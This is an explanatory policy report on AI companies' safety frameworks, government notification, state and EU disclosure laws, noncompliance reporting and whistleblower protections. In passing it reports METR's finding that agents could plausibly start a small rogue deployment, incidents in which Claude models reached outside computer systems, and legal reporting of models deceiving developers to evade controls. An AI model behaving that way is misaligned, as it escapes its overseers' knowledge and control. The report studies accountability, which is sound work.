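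METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The assessment covered companies and their internal models, so it did not depend on a model release.

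The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they could remove or anonymize their own confidential information. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But any company could withdraw without public disclosure before it approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out after seeing METR's findings.

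METR was unusually frank about the other compromises. It noted most redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this had affected the project's design and some decisions along the way. METR stood by its conclusions, but wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

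## Informing governments

Independent reviewers can criticize an AI company but can't give it orders. Governments sometimes can, and they can also keep secret the details that would be dangerous to publish. All three companies mentioned governments in their first frameworks, but only OpenAI made a standing promise to governments.

### Access, warnings and incident reports

A company can keep a government informed by giving officials access to a model for testing, by warning them that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or by reporting an incident, such as a theft of model weights or an attack in which someone used the model.

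Suppose a company finds in March that a new model could help amateurs make biological weapons, and plans to release the model in September. A warning in March would give officials six months to prepare. Access to the model in late August would let them test it but leave little time to act on the results. An incident report would come only after someone had stolen the model or done harm with it.

GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* also distinguishes giving officials information from giving them access to a model. Under its proposed voluntary scheme, companies would tell officials about their evaluations and use of compute, potentially before and throughout training. They could also let officials use the model shortly before release.

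### What the frameworks promised

The table covers the first three frameworks and the next major versions of Anthropic's and DeepMind's. None of the five documents sets a deadline for informing a government.

| Framework | Access | Warning about a threshold | Incident report | Which government | Promise to tell the public about a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | None | None | Work with authorities on the gravest misuse, from ASL-3 | Not specified | Evaluation results after release, where possible |
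| OpenAI's Beta | For model releases | None | None | Not specified | Risk ratings, with no date |
| FSF 1.0 | None | Under exploration | None | "Relevant stakeholder bodies" | None |
| RSP 2.0 | None | Promised above ASL-2 | Mentioned only as a possible safeguard | United States | Report summaries at release, but not the notice itself |
| FSF 2.0 | None | An aim, if the risk is unmitigated | None | "Appropriate" authorities | None |

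Under RSP 1.0, if a model passed the next safety level during training, Anthropic's chief executive and head of information security would meet immediately to decide whether to delete the model's weights, but the plan did not include telling anyone in government.

Anthropic also said it would consult the authorities before loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, and that it would work with law enforcement or national security agencies on the most serious cases of misuse. The second promise never took effect, because it was part of the safeguards for ASL-3 models and Anthropic had not classed any model as ASL-3 by the time it replaced version 1.0.

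In October 2023, the UK government published guidance that recommended informing the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. In March 2024, IAPS criticized the emergency clause in RSP 1.0 as much too narrow and urged Anthropic to choose a specific threshold for informing the authorities, such as ASL-3.

Anthropic adopted something close to this recommendation in October 2024, when it promised in section 7.2 of RSP 2.0 to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2. This is the only firm promise in the five documents to tell a government that a model has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic did not name the agency or specify the notice's content or timing, so a brief notice sent after release would have been enough. It also made no such promise to the British government, whose institute had already tested one of Anthropic's models.

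The clause became relevant in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, but its policy required them whenever it could not rule out the need, so it probably had to notify the US government. Anthropic announced the protections at launch, so the public could see that the trigger had occurred. But the policy did not require Anthropic to publish the notice or its date, so the public could not use it to tell whether officials had heard first.

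Under RSP 2.0, Anthropic publicly defined its weapons threshold as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but kept a confidential list of the specific abilities that worried it. It planned to share this list with organizations such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group to which its competitors belong. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that only selected organizations would receive it. Anthropic had good reason to keep the list from would-be attackers, but as a result a rival company might know better than the public what would count as crossing the threshold.

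The governance commitments in version 3.4 of the policy do not include the promise to notify the US government. Anthropic says there that it will use separate documents for legal duties that differ from the policy or go beyond it.

In the Beta framework, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases", but it did not promise governments any warnings. Since the purpose was to deepen testing, this probably meant access before release, but the wording also allows testing in the week after a launch. The clause did not cover a model that OpenAI rated critical during training and never released, though a government would especially want to know about such a model.

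Google DeepMind's plans for alerting outside bodies became firmer between the first two versions of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), but the point at which it would alert them moved later. In FSF 1.0, the company was "exploring internal policies" on alerting them when, for example, a model met its evaluation thresholds. An alert at that early-warning stage would have given officials more time than an alert under any other clause in the table. But DeepMind had committed only to exploring an internal policy, so outsiders could not have known whether it ever adopted one.

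In FSF 2.0, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if it concludes that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but only where sharing would help the development of safe AI. The information "may" include test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality and commercial considerations.

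The word "unmitigated" excludes many of the cases that would interest a government. If a model could help with a chemical attack but DeepMind judged that its filters were good enough, this clause would give DeepMind no reason to tell anyone. Officials would be relying on the company's opinion of its own safeguards without knowing that the danger existed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reached DeepMind's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks without reaching a critical level. The alerts DeepMind was considering in 2024 might have covered this model, but the 2025 clause did not. DeepMind described the finding in a public technical report, although the framework did not require it to tell any government.

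### What the companies promised the UK institute

Britain sought access to models before any of the frameworks existed. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

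In November 2023, governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, later told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". Critics looked for the agreement but found only a summary, which did not say that any company had agreed to submit its future models to the UK AI Safety Institute.

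In February 2024, the institute said it had begun testing advanced systems before release (Politico, *Rishi bides his time on AI*, 2024). Two months later, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to test the new models they were about to release. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected to "jumping through hoops" in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

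Clegg's complaint about duplication had some merit, but the two institutes had planned for this. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that they would work "in lockstep". A company that had given a model to one institute could have asked that institute to share the work with the other.

One commentator wrote that people at the institute and at one of the companies had told him privately that Politico's story was badly wrong and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. They could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret, so readers could not check which account was right.

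No one published terms stating which models the companies would share, how long before release, or what would happen if the testers found something alarming. Without those terms, outsiders could not tell whether a company that withheld a model had broken a promise or had never made one. It is possible that nobody was lying, since a minister could call a shared ambition an agreement, and an institute that had tested one company's model for a few days could truthfully say that testing had begun.

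In June 2024, Anthropic named the UK institute as a tester of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This showed that the institute had access to that model, but not whether Anthropic had agreed to share the next one.

### Reporting to Washington

The United States tried compulsory reporting as well as voluntary access. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from the largest AI developers.

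The order applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and the results of their red-teaming for dangerous capabilities.

This reporting duty was broader than anything the companies had promised in their frameworks. Because it depended on the size of a training run, a company could not avoid it by concluding that its model was safe. It also covered plans, so officials could learn of a model before it existed. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations could be more dangerous than one trained with slightly more.

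The order did not require the companies or the government to publish the reports. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made reporting quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. For a while afterward, Anthropic's RSP 2.0 still required the company to give the government a warning that federal law did not require.

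The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. These agreements led to the joint American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year.

The government announced the agreements and their purpose but did not publish the texts, so outsiders could not check whether the companies had shared every model the agreements covered. Outsiders could see the results only when the institutes chose to release them. The agreements did not include Google DeepMind and, as announced, gave the institute no power to delay a model's release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

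### California, New York and the European Union

By the end of 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had turned parts of the voluntary system into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while more modest ones that followed industry practice had passed.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is usually called SB 53, and New York's law is the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code.

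| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies publish | Their framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to an authority | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same as in California | The full framework and model reports, and incident reports |
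| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If the framework changes | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days | Much the same as in California | Send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
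| Position in late 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also partly fills a gap in the 2023 promises, which barely covered models that a company uses only internally. As Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill, developers must give the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such models, by default every three months.

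A company may therefore have to tell California officials about a dangerous internal model before the public knows the model exists. The company must summarize its own assessments, but the law does not separately require it to warn officials when a model crosses one of the company's thresholds, or give officials a right to test the model.

The definition of a reportable incident is fairly narrow. A company has to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters would probably not have been reportable unless someone had used the model to cause harm.

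The EU's Code covers more incidents. A company that follows it reports a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The European Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, a power that neither state law gives its officials.

Europeans may nevertheless learn less than Californians, because under the Code companies give the AI Office a full report on each model but publish summaries only where necessary. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), METR's template for companies following the Code, likewise provides for publishing summaries "as necessary". A company could satisfy the AI Office and publish nothing if it concluded that a summary would not help anyone assess or reduce the risks.

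The penalties also differ greatly. Gallagher argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that California's limit of $1 million per violation would do little to deter companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was then reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company with that revenue would be $600 million.

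New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the state reduced them when it amended the law. The amended act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers.

The federal government could override both state laws. Gallagher reported that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement for companies to have safety frameworks. That June, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state laws only if it passed federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's own proposal on catastrophic risks.

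### Anthropic's separate framework for California

Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025, rather than try to use its Responsible Scaling Policy to satisfy California's SB 53. The new framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law.

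Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, accused Anthropic of separating its detailed promises from its legal duties. She called the new document "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objected that it sorted risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argued that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the document, because the company had designed it to be easy to follow.

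When Anthropic published the framework, it said it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and keep the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, even where the policy differed from the law or went further. It later added in the policy that it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considered most important.

SB 53 and Anthropic's policy define catastrophic risk differently. In SB 53, it is a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's policy now uses the term for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

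Anthropic might need a second document because the definitions differ, but that doesn't explain why the second document should contain weaker promises. Anthropic could have copied its main safeguards into the compliance framework and kept the rest of its policy voluntary.

A better defence is that companies may promise less if they face legal penalties for breaking any promise. If Anthropic could be fined for missing a target in its voluntary policy, its lawyers might advise it to remove the target. Keeping the two documents separate lets Anthropic set goals it is not sure it can meet. The drawback is that readers can't assume a promise in the better-known document is legally binding.

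The separation probably mattered less for Anthropic's best-known promise, its commitment to pause training. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to drop the pause in February 2026 as long as it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both. The separation matters more for promises still in the policy, such as having outsiders review certain Risk Reports. If Anthropic broke one of those and had not repeated it in the compliance framework, California could not fine the company for failing to follow its legal framework.

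Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", but this is true only of commitments that a company includes in its legal framework. Anthropic's own framework appeared in an online viewer that made the text hard to download or copy. One reader found a direct link to the file, but people who want to check for changes should not need to search for one.

### Can telling a government replace telling the public?

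A government is a better audience than the public for some information because it can act on it in ways the public can't. If a company discovers during training that its model could help people make a biological weapon, officials can compare the finding with classified intelligence, help protect the model from theft, and warn laboratories that sell dangerous materials.

A government that knows about a danger may still do nothing. It may lack the legal power to intervene, as the US AI Safety Institute did under its 2024 agreements. It may also want the company's products for itself, or want its own country's developers to stay ahead of foreign ones. If officials receive an alarming report in confidence and ignore it, voters won't know and so can't hold them responsible.

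Confidential arrangements also depend heavily on who is in office. Trump ended the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 on his first day back as president. The public had no copies of the earlier reports, whereas anyone who saved a model card that a company published in 2024 can still read it.

Notifying only one government leaves others uninformed. The notification clause in Anthropic's RSP 2.0 covered only the United States, although people in many countries used the company's models. A public report reaches every government, including those that have no AI safety institute and no agreement with the company.

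Confidential notice therefore works best as a first step. A company could tell officials immediately, fix the most urgent problem, and then publish the date of the notice and a general description of the danger. These disclosures would have let outsiders check Anthropic's 2024 promise without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, using combined figures that do not identify the companies. If the report counted three incidents, readers could not tell whether one company was responsible for all of them.

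## Reporting a company's own failures to comply

The incidents that California will count exclude cases in which a company breaks its own framework and nobody gets hurt. Noncompliance is a company's failure to do what its framework says, while a safety incident is an event that causes harm or could easily have done so. Either can happen without the other. Anthropic broke a rule when it finished a round of tests three days late, but the delay harmed no one. No clause of its policy clearly covered the July 2026 incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced those incidents to a misconfigured third-party testing environment.

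Harmless breaches still matter because a framework is supposed to work before anything goes wrong. A company that skips its tests on five weak models does no damage, but it may also skip them on a sixth model that is dangerous. People who hear only about incidents won't learn that the company skips tests until a model has caused harm.

### From an employee to the public

Before a company announces a breach, someone inside the company normally has to notice it and tell the person responsible for the framework, who tells the board. The company then decides whether to publish it. None of the first three frameworks included a commitment to publish breaches.

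Under RSP 1.0, reports of a breach went as far as the board. Anthropic required its Responsible Scaling Officer to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about any "substantial implementation failures" without waiting for the quarterly report on deficiencies. But it promised staff an anonymous way to report noncompliance only "as part of reaching ASL-3". Until then, it did not promise employees who distrusted the officer another way to report a problem such as a skipped test. In practice, Anthropic had set up an anonymous channel to the officer by May 2024, a year before it first released a model under ASL-3 protections.

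One kind of failure would have led to a public change in Anthropic's policy. The company promised that if it discovered it had already trained a model past the next safety level, it would carry out a detailed post-mortem and then promptly update the policy. It did not promise to publish the post-mortem explaining the change.

OpenAI's Beta framework gave the board monthly reports and access to records, and gave staff a redacted view. But the reports covered the risks of OpenAI's models, and nobody was assigned to list broken rules. A director might have learned of a missing test only by noticing that its result was absent. Google DeepMind's FSF 1.0 did not mention noncompliance.

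| Framework | How staff can report a breach | What the board hears | What the company promises the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | Anonymously, but only from ASL-3 | Deficiencies, every quarter | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Beta | No channel | Monthly reports on risk | Nothing |
| FSF 1.0 | No channel | Nothing specified | Nothing |
| RSP 2.0 | Anonymously, to the officer | Breaches posing material risk, promptly | Periodic information on internal reports |
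| RSP 3.4 | Anonymously or by name, with a choice of recipients | All reports, every quarter | Departures from described safeguards, and missed goals |

### Anthropic's rules from October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy filled in much of the process for reporting noncompliance. In section 7.1, Anthropic promised to investigate staff reports of noncompliance, protect the staff who made them from retaliation, and document any corrective action. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk, but breaches that added minimal risk could wait for a quarterly summary.

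This gave the officer a lot of power over what the board heard, and the officer was not independent of the work the policy governed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post for the first year. Anthropic then gave it to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer. The officer also approved decisions to train and release models, so an employee who thought a model had been released without a required test might have had to complain to the person who had approved the release. To address this, the policy allowed complaints about the officer's own conduct to go to a board member.

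The officer also had a say in what counted as a breach. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the officer's or the chief executive's judgment and aim to clarify the text later. For example, a rule might not specify whether a deadline applies to starting a round of tests or finishing it. If a team started on time but finished two weeks late, the officer could decide that the deadline applied only to starting, and there would be no breach to report.

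In section 7.2, Anthropic promised to "periodically release information on internal reports of potential instances of non-compliance". Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had made a similar promise. But "periodically" sets no deadline, and Anthropic could satisfy the requirement for "information" by releasing only the number of reports. Because the promise covers internal reports, it is also unclear whether it would include a breach that management discovered itself. Anthropic also promised information on "other implementation challenges", which might cover that case.

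Version 3.4, from July 2026, improves internal reporting but weakens Anthropic's commitment to public disclosure. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices must include an executive who does not answer to the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance "whether substantiated or not", so the officer can no longer keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. However, Anthropic now says only that it "may" tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It removed its promise of periodic information without mentioning this in the changelog.

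Risk Reports make up for some of this because they must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report and any missed goals in the company's safety roadmap, but they do not have to cover every broken procedure. For example, if Anthropic failed to brief the Trust or commission its annual compliance review, no safeguard would have changed, and no clause would clearly require it to tell the public.

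### Four lapses in the first year

After reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic described four ways in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the requirements. It published them on its page of policy updates on October 15, 2024, the same day as version 2.0. RSP 1.0 had not required this disclosure.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did next | What an outsider would have needed to find it |
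|---|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months | The dates of both rounds |
| It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, as one reading required | Removed the ambiguity | A list of the tasks it used |
| It left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations | Began tracking such gaps | The methods used in each evaluation |
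| It did not design the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin | Replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates | The reasoning behind the pass marks |

Outsiders could not have established any of these from what Anthropic had published about its testing. They had a hint of the elicitation problem only because Anthropic disclosed in May 2024 that an internal team had raised possible under-elicitation in the company's tests of Claude 3 Opus. The board had received the team's comments, and the US Commerce Department a summary. The comments may have concerned an earlier round of tests than the October list did.

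The missing elicitation techniques could have made Anthropic's models look much weaker than they were. One of these techniques was best-of-N, in which testers let a model attempt a task several times and keep the best answer. Anthropic believed there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

The missing safety margin was potentially more serious. RSP 1.0 let a model grow fourfold between tests, so if the true margin in the affected domain was only threefold, a model that narrowly missed the pass mark could have gone a third beyond the danger point before the next test. Anthropic did not name the domain. It explained that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions, which it thought were safe enough while models were improving smoothly with scale.

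Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed "minimal risk to the safety of our models". This is easy to believe of the late tests, since the staff used the three extra days to improve them. The replacement tasks were also plausibly better than the placeholders. But when it announced the new policy, Anthropic also argued that its evaluation methodology had still shown its models to be sufficiently far from the thresholds. Two of the lapses were flaws in that methodology, so its results are weak evidence that the flaws did not matter.

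The announcement also gave a milder account than the updates page. It left out the safety margin, and it referred to getting "slightly better model performance" where the page said that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". Someone who read only the announcement would have thought that the lapses were mostly clerical.

The timing of the disclosure was another weakness. Anthropic revealed that it had missed the three-month deadline only on the day it replaced that deadline with a six-month one. If it had disclosed the delay when it happened, people could have debated, before the company decided, whether to relax the deadline or hire more testers.

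### What Anthropic reported later

By May 26, 2026, Anthropic had added no further lapses to its updates page, though it had used the page that April to announce that it had met two of its safety goals. The page also had no information on internal reports of noncompliance, even though version 2.0 and its two revisions had been in force for 16 months. Perhaps nobody had made a report, or Anthropic had released the information elsewhere. If not, the company seems not to have kept its promise to release such information periodically.

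The most serious lapse Anthropic has disclosed is an 11-month gap in its bioweapon filters, which it reported in the August 2026 Risk Report. According to Constantin, a setting intended only for internal use switched off the filters for roughly 50,000 contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models. The same setting switched off logging, so only the raw transcripts were available for review.

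This safety failure also seems to have broken Anthropic's own rule for trusted users, though nobody intended it. In version 2.0, Anthropic allowed such users weaker safeguards only if other controls, such as vetting and logs, gave "equivalent levels of assurance". The changelog lists no change to that clause between then and May 2025, when the gap opened. The logs were off, and although outside vendors had vetted the contractors, Anthropic later found that many of those vendors could not have screened out the attackers it was worried about.

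Anthropic then looked for harm by having a model check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that the gap did little damage, although its strength depends on how well the model flagged risky transcripts.

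Anthropic's delay in noticing the problem is more worrying. It had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report, so the report was wrong but not dishonest. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that "other, similar issues unknown to us" existed. A company that promises to publish its breaches can publish only those it has found.

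A company can also find a problem and withhold it. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions. According to Constantin, a criticism in the model's review was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but did not add the incident. Readers know about this omission only because Anthropic chose to publish the review. This is an unusual way to check for omissions, but it does not replace an independent reader, since Anthropic built the model and decided what it could see.

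### Employees and exit agreements

If a company doesn't disclose a breach, its employees may be the only people who know about it. Employees who speak up can lose their jobs, and in 2024 it emerged that former employees who speak up could also lose a lot of money.

That May, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the terms.

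The secrecy clause made it particularly hard for outsiders to learn anything. People can infer very little from a former safety researcher's silence if she might have signed an agreement that she can't mention. Without that possibility, they might reasonably take her lack of criticism as a sign that she saw nothing alarming.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The same problem applied to the frameworks, since breaking a voluntary promise was not usually a crime. The signatories asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent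 expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential information public after other routes had failed.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 McCandlish, then the Responsible Scaling Officer, said that the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic promised in version 2.0 of its framework that no non-disparagement clause would stop employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns in public, or from disclosing that they had signed one.

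Anthropic's promise covers criticism but does not mention confidentiality. A former employee can call the company careless about testing without breaking a non-disparagement clause. To prove it, she might have to reveal the date of a test or the contents of an internal report, which a confidentiality agreement could still forbid. The open letter's request about confidential information would have helped her, but the promise does not go that far. The promise also leaves out contractors, although the people using the unfiltered models were best placed to notice that the filters were off.

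The companies have since published more about their internal channels. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework directs employees who suspect a violation to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI published in October 2024. OpenAI promises to investigate but does not commit to publishing what it finds.

Anthropic has published a policy specifically for reporting breaches of its framework. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, found that people outside the company, such as research partners and evaluation organizations, also seem able to use it. People can report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX. AIWI cautioned that the document is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under separate policies that were not public at the time. In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revised version that lets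 employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help, since staff may be unsure how to read an ambiguous rule and reluctant to accuse a colleague.

All these channels are internal to the company. They make the board more likely to hear about a breach, but an employee who wants the public to know still has to risk speaking out, with whatever protection the law provides.

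### Why a company might keep quiet

If two companies each miss five testing deadlines and only one admits it, anyone who counts admissions will conclude that the honest company is less reliable. This gives companies a reason not to report their failures.

Anthropic's experience shows that reporting failures can bring a company further scrutiny. On August 10, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic reported that its models had got into outside systems, US congressman Greg Casar led a demand for more information. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones. The questions were sensible, but a company that had never reviewed its test runs would have had no incidents to report and would not have received a letter.

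Precise commitments make the problem worse because they are easier to breach. Anthropic had committed to test every three months, so finishing three days late was a breach. DeepMind was only "aiming" to test that often, so it could have finished three weeks late without a breach. A company that expects to have to report its breaches can protect itself by making vaguer commitments, which would leave the public worse off.

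Companies also have legitimate reasons to be cautious. Employees might hesitate to report a colleague's mistake if they expect to read about it in the news. A company whose framework is legally binding might admit to an offence by disclosing that it didn't comply. These are reasons to leave out names and get legal advice before publishing, but they don't justify hiding that a test was late.

One argument for publishing anyway is that it lets outsiders check the company's own judgment of the risk. When Anthropic calls the risk from a lapse minimal, readers can disagree only if they know what the lapse was. They might accept that three days made no difference and still object to the missing safety margin. If only the board hears about a lapse, the only people assessing it are also responsible for the company's success.

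Publishing failures can also help other developers. According to Constantin, Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly to prompt them to check for the same gaps. A setting that silently disables both a filter and its logs could exist at any company that uses contractors. By August 2026, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. They may have checked and found nothing, or they may not have checked.

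Well-informed readers may not punish honesty as much as companies fear. The August report moderately improved thezvi's opinion of Anthropic, because he had already assumed that the company was making mistakes at least as bad as the ones it disclosed and was surprised that it chose to reveal them. But most people will see only a headline about 133 million unfiltered conversations, and few will ask what other companies have left out.

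Companies would gain less from staying silent about breaches if they reported on them regularly. A company could promise to publish, every six months, a list of its known breaches with the date, rule and correction for each, or a statement that it had found none. Outsiders would notice a missing report. A false report would be riskier for the company than saying nothing, because any employee or auditor who knew of a breach could contradict it. If Anthropic had made this promise in October 2024, readers of its updates page would have known whether the next 16 months without an entry meant that it had found no breaches.

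## What outsiders found when they tried to check

AI companies rarely list their own broken promises, so academics, watchdog groups and journalists have looked for them by comparing the companies' pledges with the public record. Some reviewed hundreds of documents, and others asked the companies' press offices.

### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues did the most systematic check, scoring 16 companies on the eight White House commitments. Fifteen had signed in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. Commitment 6, on public reporting, became seven indicators, one of which was whether a company reported the results of adversarial testing.

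That made 480 company-indicator pairs. For each pair, the researchers looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by December 31, 2024. They read model cards, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. All four researchers then discussed the rest. Disagreement on a quarter of the pairs is high, since two people answering at random would disagree on about half. The researchers attributed the disagreements mainly to vague commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published.

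On average, companies satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI satisfied the most, with 25, and Apple the fewest, with 4. The table shows the results for the three companies that wrote the first frameworks.

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Evidence the researchers did not find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 80% | 83% | 77% | |
| Public reporting | 100% | 71% | 86% | OpenAI: limitations and appropriate uses. Google: results of adversarial testing |
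| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | Google: sharing with governments |
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | Google: coverage of every listed risk |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | Anthropic: limits on access. OpenAI: a program to detect insider threats. Google: the same, and security practices for weights |

The overall ranking of these three companies means little. Anthropic received a point on each of four indicators about labelling AI-generated audio and images, although it made no models that produce them. Without those indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%, the same as Google.

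Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among eleven companies that scored zero, although it has full marks in their score tables. In the abstract of the version published in October 2025, they also give the overall average as 52% instead of 53%, which Palantir's three points would roughly explain.

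### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn the point. It does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised the White House to protect their model weights, but not to publish how they did it, and some of those details would help someone steal the weights.

For example, the researchers gave Anthropic a zero for limiting access to weights because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. The score does not show that any employee could copy Claude.

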